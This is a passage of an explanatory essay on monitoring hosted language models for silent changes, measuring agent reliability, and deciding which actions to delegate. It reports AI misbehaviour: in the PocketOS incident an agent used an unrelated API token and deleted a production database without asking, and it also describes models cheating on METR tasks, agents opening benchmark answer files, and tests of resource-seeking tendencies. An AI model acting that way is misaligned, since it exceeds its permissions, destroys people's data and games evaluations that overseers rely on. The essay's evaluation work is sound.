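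Chauvin and colleagues compared their test with two others on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They scored each test by how well it separated altered models from unaltered ones, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Their test scored 0.915, a test using 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and one that compares samples of generated text scored 0.670. The margins of error for the top two overlap, so the overall scores don't show that the new test is better than the algebra questions. But at GPT-4.1's prices, checking one model every hour for a year would cost 14 cents with the new test and $332 with the algebra questions.

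They then checked 189 real services from ten companies every hour for more than four months. They flagged a change only when S was far above its recent average for that service. This gave 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A downloaded copy of the weights never changes, but the company that hosts the model can still change its precision, software or chips, and the test can't distinguish these from a change of weights.

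The count partly reflects which services the researchers monitored. OpenAI, xAI and Azure ran 37 of the 189, and the other seven companies, which serve open-weight models, ran the rest. But the seven companies had more suspected changes even per service, with just over one a year. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had about one per service every four years, and none of those were at OpenAI.

Nobody has confirmed that the 37 changes happened. When the researchers asked some companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, although Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. In one case the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a harmless change in how the software displayed them. The test also works only on services that return probabilities. On OpenRouter, a popular gateway to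 many companies' models, only 23 per cent of the services the researchers could reach returned them.

A faster chip can trigger the test without making any practical difference to someone who relies on an agent, and the test doesn't show whether the agent still asks before deleting things. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) instead tests a chosen behaviour and allows for small changes. Each prompt goes to both the original model and the current one, and a separate program scores the two replies between 0 and 1, for example for how offensive they are.

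The test keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each prompt, it multiplies the total by (1 + d) / exp(ε), where d measures the difference between the two scores and ε is the amount of change the user will tolerate. A small network, trained on the earlier prompts, converts the scores before d is calculated to make any consistent difference easier to detect. If the behaviour hasn't changed by more than the user tolerates, the total doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. So the user can check after every prompt and stop as soon as the total reaches 20, without causing more false alarms.

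If d were always 0.1 and the user tolerated no change (ε = 0), the total would pass 20 after 32 prompts. If ε were 0.05, it would take 67. Real differences vary from prompt to prompt, and Richter and colleagues typically needed hundreds of prompts. When they removed the safety training from three open models, the test detected nearly 80 per cent of the changes even for the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original. False alarms stayed below 5 per cent.

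### Testing for a change in disposition

Some of the most worrying changes are in how readily a model will do something it shouldn't. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests and passing up chances to extend its own access. Kaplan argues that many studies of changes in disposition report a difference between two versions without first measuring how much a single version varies from run to run.

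He did this with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model, so the true difference is zero and any measured difference is noise. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested whether a model would seek more resources or access than its task needed. Another language model judged the answers. Kaplan ran the null test on 40 versions and settings of two small open models. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval around the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

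Kaplan also used the size of the noise to calculate the smallest change the test would usually detect. It was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, and between about 6.5 and 11 points for the same model with reasoning off and for Llama 3.1 8B. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. Changes in rare behaviour are even harder to detect. A researcher would need about 4,000 independent answers from each version to tell a misbehaviour rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent.

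Kaplan then deliberately changed the models by training them further on medical advice. In each version, a different share of the advice was subtly harmful. The table shows how Qwen3.5-9B's share of acceptable answers about resources and access changed, compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

| Share of harmful advice | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
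| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, a test with reasoning on would have found nothing wrong, though the same weights gave far fewer acceptable answers with reasoning off. In another experiment with the same share of harmful advice, about 256 tokens of reasoning removed roughly four-fifths of the change. Kaplan offers several possible explanations, including that reasoning lets the model's original safety training take effect again. Whatever the cause, a provider that shortened a model's reasoning to save money could expose behaviour that tests with full reasoning had missed.

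Kaplan did not test any provider's updates, and the two models he used are much smaller than the leading ones. The closest evidence he cites about a hosted model is a study by Kirgis and colleagues. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. But Kaplan notes that the study, like others of its kind, does not state how small a change its method could detect.

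### What providers disclose

Users would have less need for these tests if they could look up what had changed. Abraham and Bucknall examined how much nine developers disclose about the models they serve: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. On their 29-question scorecard, OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37 points, and Meta scored lowest, with 8.

| Practice | Developers, out of nine |
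|---|---|
| Gives models dated or versioned identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes release notes | 8 |
| Publishes numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| Documents snapshots that users can pin | 5 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested for safety | 1 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the served model is the one it tested | 0 |

The developers publish a good deal about safety, but outsiders can't connect the results to the system they are using. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but not the dated snapshots that produced them. Anthropic is the only developer that names a snapshot, but Abraham and Bucknall give it partial credit because some of its results are the highest scores from several internal versions.

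The zero in the last row is partly due to a strict standard. A dated identifier is only the provider's claim about which model produced a reply, and Abraham and Bucknall require a way to check that the model, the system prompt and the filters all match what the provider tested. They cite Replicate, a hosting company, as evidence that providers could do better. Replicate identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so any change to the contents changes the code. This is an improvement on a name, but users must still trust Replicate to run the version the code identifies.

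One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the developers independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. For questions on which every developer scored zero, Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples, which makes those results more trustworthy. The scores measure what developers make public, so a low score doesn't show that a developer has changed its models in secret.

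Independent testing could fill some of the gaps, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that prohibit it or could be read that way. Most of these clauses restrict using the service to build or study competing products. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or oversight.

They also propose three triggers for disclosure. The provider would have to repeat the full safety evaluation if an update changes the model's benchmark scores by more than a fixed amount or gives it a dangerous new ability. It would have to update its documentation if the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts drift past a threshold. It would also have to record publicly, within a set time, any change to a component such as the system prompt, a filter or the reasoning budget.

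Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and expect providers to object to the cost and the loss of flexibility. They also recognise that a provider could keep its model's behaviour steady on the fixed prompts while changing it on others. The rule about components avoids that weakness because it doesn't depend on any score. A deadline for reporting could let a provider block a new jailbreak before it reports the change. If the provider had halved the reasoning budget in the week between the user's test and the agent's "prune", the public record would have given her a reason to test again.

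## How reliable models are when they act

When the user tests her agent again, she will probably get one number, the share of test tasks it completed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this number leaves out most of what she needs to know before relying on the agent. The paper defines reliability as how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent performs, and how limited the harm from its failures is.

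### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each try the same hundred maintenance tasks many times. The first always completes the same 80 and fails the other 20. The second has an 80 per cent chance of completing each task on each attempt. Both have an average success rate of 80 per cent.

Rabanser and colleagues separate such agents with a measure called outcome consistency. If p is an agent's success rate on one task over repeated runs, the task's score is

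(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tasks solved at least once in eight runs | 80% | over 99.99% |
| Tasks solved in all eight runs | 80% | 17% |

Researchers call the last two measures pass@8 and pass^8. The final figure for the second agent is 0.8⁸, or 0.168.

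The first agent is easier to supervise, because one trial of each task shows which 20 to give to a person. A successful trial of the second agent is only weak evidence that its next run will succeed. But the second agent is more useful for tasks where a program can check the result and a failed attempt does no damage, which excludes deleting a storage volume. It would complete 99.2 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, including ones that the first agent never completes.

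### Fifteen models, two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves in repeated runs under the same conditions, and robustness is how well it performs when conditions change. Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence indicates how likely it is to have succeeded. Safety, in their narrow sense, covers how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how severe the violations are.

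Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files or running code. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds, and passes if the database ends up in the correct state. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They ran every task five times.

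Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores from the final version of the study, averaged over the two benchmarks. Every measure except accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | Lowest of the 15 | Highest | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Same outcome on each run | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
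| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Same use of resources | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to reworded requests | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Telling successes from failures | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Safety | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall reliability, without safety | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

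### How often do repeated runs agree?

With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the outcomes match, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if they split three to two. The best outcome consistency, 0.87, therefore means the runs disagreed on 14 to 20 per cent of tasks. The lowest, 0.55, means they disagreed on 47 to 70 per cent.

An agent can score high on outcome consistency by failing every time. On GAIA, the least accurate agent, Claude 3 Haiku, solved 12.9 per cent of the questions, but Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows it tied for the highest outcome consistency, at 0.84. On τ-bench, it solved 20.5 per cent and scored 0.76, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page. GPT-5.5 solved 62.8 per cent of the GAIA questions, with an outcome consistency of 0.60. Outcome consistency is therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

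Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. The second agent in the example above has a true score of 0.36, but by chance its five runs on a task will sometimes all succeed. Its expected measured score is

0.36 + 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 5 = 0.49

A worse problem was that the preprint's consistency formula gave 0 to every task on which the runs did not all agree, until four readers pointed out the mistake. Consistency figures quoted from the preprint are therefore out of date.

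Rabanser and colleagues also measure how consistent an agent's steps are between runs, comparing both the mix of actions and their order. Suppose an agent lists the volumes, checks which are in use and deletes one, and on the next run it lists, deletes and then checks. The mix is identical, so it scores 1. The order score is 1 minus the number of single changes needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Here that is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. All 15 agents scored lower on order than on mix. Order often doesn't matter in customer service, but a check can't prevent a mistaken deletion if the agent runs it afterwards.

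The resource score measures how much time, money and tool use vary between runs. A score of 0.74 corresponds to a typical spread of about 30 per cent of the mean.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, which leaves only variation from sources such as rounding. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so their runs may also vary because of random sampling, and their consistency isn't quite comparable with that of other models.

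### Changed conditions

Each robustness score is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed or when the data format changed, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".

The fault test was mild, however. The software interfered with one tool call in five, but it then retried the call itself up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 per cent chance of recovery. By the paper's pseudocode, the share of calls on which the agent would actually meet a fault is

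0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

At that rate, about two-thirds of tasks with 20 tool calls would contain no visible fault, so the high scores are weak evidence about how agents behave during a real outage.

Rewording the request did more harm. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA solved 68.5 per cent of the questions as written. Its score of 0.77 for rewording implies that it solved about 53 per cent when they contained typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Rewording generally did less harm on τ-bench, perhaps because the airline's tools leave fewer ways to act on a misreading.

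Some of the loss may come from rewordings that changed the meaning. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the rewordings, and Rabanser and colleagues print one in which "3 checked bags" became "a few bags with me---three total", which could also describe hand luggage. That example uses a different style of rewording from the one behind the main results, but an agent shouldn't lose marks for noticing a difference in meaning that the test's designers missed.

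### An agent's confidence in its own success

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded. They used these ratings to measure the agent's calibration and discrimination. The discrimination score is the fraction of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher rating. Random ratings would score 0.5.

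An agent that succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks and gives each a 70 per cent chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user decide which tasks to check.

Calibration has improved much in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but discrimination has not improved consistently. The most accurate agent in the table scored 0.54 for discrimination, barely better than random. On τ-bench, keeping only the tasks that an agent gave its highest confidence ratings usually raised accuracy no more than keeping a random selection, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, selecting tasks this way helped somewhat for most models.

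Rabanser and colleagues chose self-ratings because anyone who uses a model through an ordinary interface can get them. But the agent gives its rating after it has finished, when the volume is already gone. A rating requested before the command might be better or worse, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Breaking the rules

To measure safety, GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for violations, such as changing a booking without the customer's consent or refunding the wrong amount. The score is

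safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A run that breaks any rules has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its worst violation. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64 per cent of runs, with an average severity of 0.70, which gives a score of 1 − 0.64 × 0.70 = 0.55. Recent leading models broke rules much less often, but incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

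Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe, but their safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits a violation of severity 1 in 1 per cent of runs scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a violation of severity 0.25 in 4 per cent of runs. A company would not consider the two agents equally safe if the first destroyed a database and the second made small mistakes that someone could correct in a minute.

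The sample is also too small to rule out rare disasters. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs. Even if the runs were independent and none contained a violation, the true violation rate could be as high as 2.3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may also miss violations or report ones that didn't happen.

### What goes into the overall score

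The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. For predictability, Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination:

predictability = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The metrics are described as independent of accuracy, but predictability depends on it. An agent that always reports full confidence loses nothing on a success and one point on a failure, so its predictability equals its accuracy.

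The most accurate agent has an overall reliability of 0.85, and the least accurate has 0.69. About four-fifths of this difference comes from predictability, which is 0.81 for the most accurate agent and 0.43 for the least accurate. Consistency and robustness together account for the rest.

Rabanser and colleagues mainly find that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy, but how much more slowly depends on the scale. From the lowest score to the highest, accuracy rises by 63 percentage points and reliability by only 0.18, but reliability had less room to rise. The difference is smaller as a share of the distance to a perfect score, where accuracy covers 76 per cent and reliability 58 per cent. The individual reliability measures are better evidence for the finding, particularly the weak discrimination of the most accurate agent.

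An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so one objection is that reliability will improve on its own as models do. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but point out that current ones are far from perfect. Agents with 80 per cent accuracy can differ widely in consistency, as the two above show. Rabanser and colleagues also agree that consistency isn't always desirable, for instance in a brainstorming tool, and suggest that users weight the measures to suit their purpose.

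A single score is also a poor guide to how reliable a model will be in a particular deployment. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's overall reliability was 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other. The researchers also used only one surrounding program for each benchmark, and a different one could change the results. The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats reliability as a claim about one deployment, with its own model version, tools and credentials. Under its scheme, good average performance can't make up for failing a minimum safety requirement, and changing the model or adding a tool can void the claim.

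### Success over many steps

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition doesn't yet transfer to agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure or which conditions an agent will face. They score each task as a whole and leave the question of how errors build up over long sessions to future work.

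The simplest model of how errors build up assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, that steps are independent, and that a single error makes the task fail. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. With p = 0.99, an agent completes 10 steps about 90 per cent of the time and 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time.

Real errors aren't independent, partly because tasks differ. Suppose the agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2 per cent of steps in the other half. The average error rate per step is still 1 per cent, but the agent now completes 100 steps in

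0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.57

or 57 per cent of tasks. The errors fall on the same tasks, where one would have been enough to cause failure. Errors can also cause further errors, as Sinha and colleagues found when models read their own mistakes.

An agent that notices an error may be able to repair it. If it repairs a share r of its errors, the chance of success becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

| Steps | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
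|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 61% |

Over long tasks, repairing errors can matter as much as avoiding them, but the checks have to be accurate. If an agent makes an error on 1 per cent of steps and repairs nine in ten of those errors, it completes about 90 per cent of 100-step tasks. If its checks also spoil one correct step in 200, that falls to about 55 per cent.

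Some errors cannot be repaired. If 10 of the 100 steps are deletions without a backup, the agent's chance of success is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.999⁹⁰, or 83 per cent, even though it repairs nine in ten of its other errors. Improving its ability to recover would raise this to 90 per cent at most. Raising it further would require fewer mistaken deletions or a way to reverse them.

### Does one failure rate fit?

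Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed in 2025 that an agent's results on tasks of different lengths might follow from a constant rate of failure. It is the independent-steps model with time in place of steps. If H is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

success = 2^(−t/H)

The length H resembles the half-life of a radioactive element. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, calls it the 50 per cent time horizon and measures a task's length by the time it takes a skilled person. A two-hour horizon therefore does not directly measure how long the agent can run.

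Ord's constant-rate model predicts the other horizons from the 50 per cent horizon, H. The task length at which success falls to 80 per cent should be log(0.8) / log(0.5), or 32 per cent, of H. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80 per cent horizon should have been about 93 minutes. METR estimated 27 minutes, or 9 per cent of H. For 27-minute tasks, Ord's model predicts 94 per cent success rather than 80.

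Differences between tasks could explain this. If an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on 40 per cent of tasks and 18 hours on the other 60 per cent, its average success rate falls quickly at first, as it starts to fail the difficult tasks, and then slowly. The rate reaches 80 per cent at 28 minutes and 50 per cent at 4 hours 46 minutes, close to METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5.

Many other mixtures would also fit, since this one was chosen to match two numbers. The failure rate might also fall during a task, perhaps because the agent is most likely to go wrong when it first interprets the request. METR reads both horizons off a smooth curve fitted to results for tasks of many lengths, so the curve's shape also affects the ratio between the horizons.

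Repeated runs help to distinguish these explanations, because differences between tasks make the same tasks fail repeatedly. Rabanser and colleagues' results on other benchmarks suggest such differences. The most accurate agent scored 0.85 for outcome consistency over five runs, whereas its expected score would have been 0.49 if it had had the same 80 per cent chance of success on every task.

The constant-rate model requires particular care when a user needs a high success rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, it gives a 99 per cent horizon of about four minutes, while the model that mixes two kinds of task gives one minute. Neither figure is a measurement. It would help the user more to know which kind of task she has, because the same agent's half-life is 36 times as long on one kind as on the other.

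### METR's latest horizons

METR's figures have risen quickly. On its revised task set, introduced in January 2026, GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

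METR warns that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes nearly all the tasks in a test, the results can show that its horizon is long, but not how long.

The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, from June 2026, also depended on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider its figures robust. Suppose a model passes six of ten four-hour tasks, two of them by cheating. Its success rate is 60 per cent if the evaluator accepts all six passes, 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, and 50 per cent if the evaluator drops the two runs. The model's 50 per cent horizon is therefore longer than four hours under the first rule, shorter under the second, and exactly four hours under the third.

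Rabanser and colleagues found a related problem when they audited the program that connected models to the GAIA benchmark. Agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and in many cases an agent had gone straight to a website that hosted a copy of them. The researchers removed the answers from the file and blocked common sites that host the benchmark before producing the final results. Otherwise, an agent that copied the right answer every time would have scored as both accurate and consistent.

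## Deciding which actions to hand to a model

Time horizons and reliability scores measure how often agents succeed on test tasks, but not how much harm a particular failure would do. A user deciding whether to let an agent delete storage volumes has to weigh both. In April 2026, such a deletion seriously disrupted PocketOS, a small software company, and much of the damage depended on things other than the model.

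### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in the post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the company kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider.

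By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details. Without asking anyone, it looked for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single request to delete a volume, which held the production database. Railway's system didn't require confirmation. The volume was gone nine seconds later, and its backups seemed to be gone too.

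Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken.

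Crane wrote on 25 April that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", which was Friday the 24th. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also give 24 April. Some reports, such as wowhow's *AI Agent Deleted Startup Database in 9 Seconds*, give the 25th, probably from the date of the post.

Railway gave its side within days in Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts match on the request but differ on the token and the backups.

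| | Crane, 25 April | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Deleted a production volume, with no confirmation | Agrees, and adds that this route had no undo |
| The token | Railway doesn't let users limit a token by operation, environment or resource | This token covered the whole account, but narrower ones existed |
| The backups | Stored on the same volume, so deleted with it | Only looked unavailable, and Railway also had off-site disaster backups |
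| Recovery | After 30 hours, Railway couldn't say whether it was possible | Complete |

Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April, in a message that appears in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the recovery took two days, while SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data from the disaster backups in about an hour. Both can be right if the hour covers only the restoration itself.

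Nobody has independently confirmed what happened on Crane's machine before the request. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised caution because some details came from the chatbot. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### The agent's part

The agent's "confession" is less informative than it looks. The rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. A request to Railway isn't a git command, so the agent stretched the rule to cover what it had done. The session's log could show whether the agent had looked up the volume first. But the log can't establish that a guess about staging led to the request, because a model's later explanation may not describe what caused its action.

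If Crane's account is right, the agent deleted something without being asked to, using a token it had not been given for the task. Anthropic had already seen similar behaviour. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*, the company wrote in its pre-release report that the model could be "overly agentic", taking risky actions without asking permission. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company on the model's "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" when Anthropic's own staff tried it.

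Abdelwahab attributes the deletion partly to next-word prediction, but that can't explain it, because a model that had stopped to ask Crane about the login problem would also have been predicting tokens. Models that work this way also differ widely in how often they do damage. On a test of destructive actions in production systems, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25 per cent of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 0.8 per cent, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's reports.

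### What the token and the backups allowed

Railway's tokens can cover an account, a workspace, a project or a single environment within a project. Crane was therefore wrong that they can't be limited by environment, though Abdelwahab admits that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. But Crane also complained that he couldn't limit what a token does, and Abdelwahab's list doesn't include one that can change domains but can't delete volumes. If Crane needed the token for production domains, one limited to the production environment might still have allowed the database to be deleted.

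The backup design caused more of the damage. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but a deletion requested through the API took effect immediately. Crane says he contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. If the website's delay had also applied to the API, he could have cancelled the deletion before his customers noticed. Railway has since extended the delay to the API and to the deletion of backups.

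The deletion would not have happened without the agent's mistake, but it led to a lost weekend because there was no delay in place, and the off-site copies prevented a permanent loss. A better model would have been less likely to make the mistake, but it would not have added a delay or affected the off-site copies.

### Fifty dollars against a million

Suppose that letting an agent perform an action saves G dollars when it succeeds and costs L dollars when it fails, and that it fails with probability p. On average, delegating is worth

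(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is zero when p = G / (G + L). If the action saves $50 and a failure costs $1 million, the break-even failure rate is 50 / 1,000,050, or about one in 20,000. (These figures are only for illustration. Crane's post doesn't put a total on his losses.)

Even an agent that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time would lose about $950 per action on average here. The user might not find this out for a long time, because she has a 90 per cent chance of getting through her first 100 deletions without a failure, which would save her $5,000.

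Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a fuller version of this calculation. They also subtract the costs of running the model, of retries and of human review, so a safeguard is worthwhile only if it saves at least as much as it costs. For harms that can't defensibly be priced, such as a severe medical error, they set a maximum probability that no saving can justify exceeding. A company that would close if it lost its data might do the same, since an average over thousands of deletions is of little use if the company wouldn't survive the first failure.

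### Sixty thousand trials without a failure

How could the user show that an agent fails less than once in 20,000 times? Suppose she runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. She can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would make it less than 5 per cent probable. The borderline rate satisfies

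(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of one in 20,000, n has to be about 60,000, or 59,914 by the exact formula. If each trial takes ten minutes on a test copy, that is 10,000 hours. A single failure would raise n to about 95,000.

By the same rule, 130 clean runs on the airline benchmark would leave open an expected loss of $23,000 per deletion.

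Arguably, the decision doesn't require 95 per cent confidence, because expected loss depends on the average of the possible failure rates, not on the highest rate that the trials leave open. If a Bayesian starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the average after n trials without a failure is 1 / (n + 2), so the break-even point comes after about 20,000 trials. That is a third as many trials, but still far more than most companies will run before they let an agent tidy up their storage.

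The user is making a statistical inference about the agent. She can draw it whether or not the model infers anything, just as she could about a valve or a batch of fuses.

Her conclusion holds only for the same model, the same kind of task and the same environment. The trials must also be independent, so identical runs of one task count as a single trial.

A change in the environment can raise an agent's failure rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose the agent deletes the wrong volume only after a credential mismatch, and mismatches came up in one of every 1,000 test tasks. Her 60,000 trials then included about 60 mismatches. By the rule of three, 60 mismatches without a wrong deletion leave open a 5 per cent chance of one after each mismatch. At the mismatch rate in her tests, this amounts to 0.001 × 0.05, or one failure in 20,000 tasks. If the company then changes how it stores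 its passwords, and mismatches come up in one task in ten, the failure rate could be 0.1 × 0.05, or one in 200.

### What an update does to the evidence

Suppose instead that the environment stays the same and that her trials have convinced her that the failure rate is only one in 100,000. The expected loss is $10 per deletion, so delegating is clearly worthwhile. But she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the provider has since changed something that raises the rate to one in 100. Her estimate is now

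0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00011

or about one in 9,100. The expected loss has gone from $10 to $110, more than twice the saving. More trials before the update couldn't have prevented this. Even if they had proved that the old system never failed, a 1 per cent chance of the new rate would cost her $100 per deletion.

A 1 per cent chance is plausible. A host that changes its service about once a year has about a 2 per cent chance of doing so in any given week. One monitoring study found suspected changes at roughly that yearly rate at some companies. Most such changes will be harmless, but the user usually can't tell which.

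Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, conclude that testing has to continue for as long as the system runs, because a system that passes its tests may start to fail after an unannounced update. They call continuous regression testing, which reruns a fixed set of cases, the only reliable defence against unnoticed deterioration. It is a good defence against large changes. A set of 300 cases has a 95 per cent chance of showing at least one failure if the failure rate has risen to one in 100, but only a 26 per cent chance if it has risen to one in 1,000, which is still 20 times the break-even rate.

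### Cheaper failures need less proof

Most companies can't run 60,000 trials after every update, but they can change the other numbers in the calculation.

| Measure | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Rules out some failures and limits the damage from others | Someone has to set up access for each task |
| Reversible operations | Lower the loss, if someone notices in time | Data that should go stays longer |
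| Separate backups | Lower the loss | Storage, practice restores, and the loss of recent changes |
| Dry runs | Lower the failure rate, if someone checks the result | Delay |
| Human confirmation | Lowers the failure rate by the share of mistakes people catch | Staff time and fading attention |
| Fixed snapshots | Remove one reason for the failure rate to change | Missed fixes, and a forced move when the provider retires the snapshot |
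| Re-testing after updates | Reveals large rises in the failure rate | Repeated test runs |

A delay before deletion has the most dramatic effect. Suppose a mistaken deletion costs $1,000 in disruption if someone cancels it within 48 hours, and $1 million otherwise. If people notice 99 per cent of mistakes in time, the average loss is

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

The break-even rate rises to about one in 221, and the number of clean trials needed falls from 60,000 to about 660. A company could run that many in a few days.

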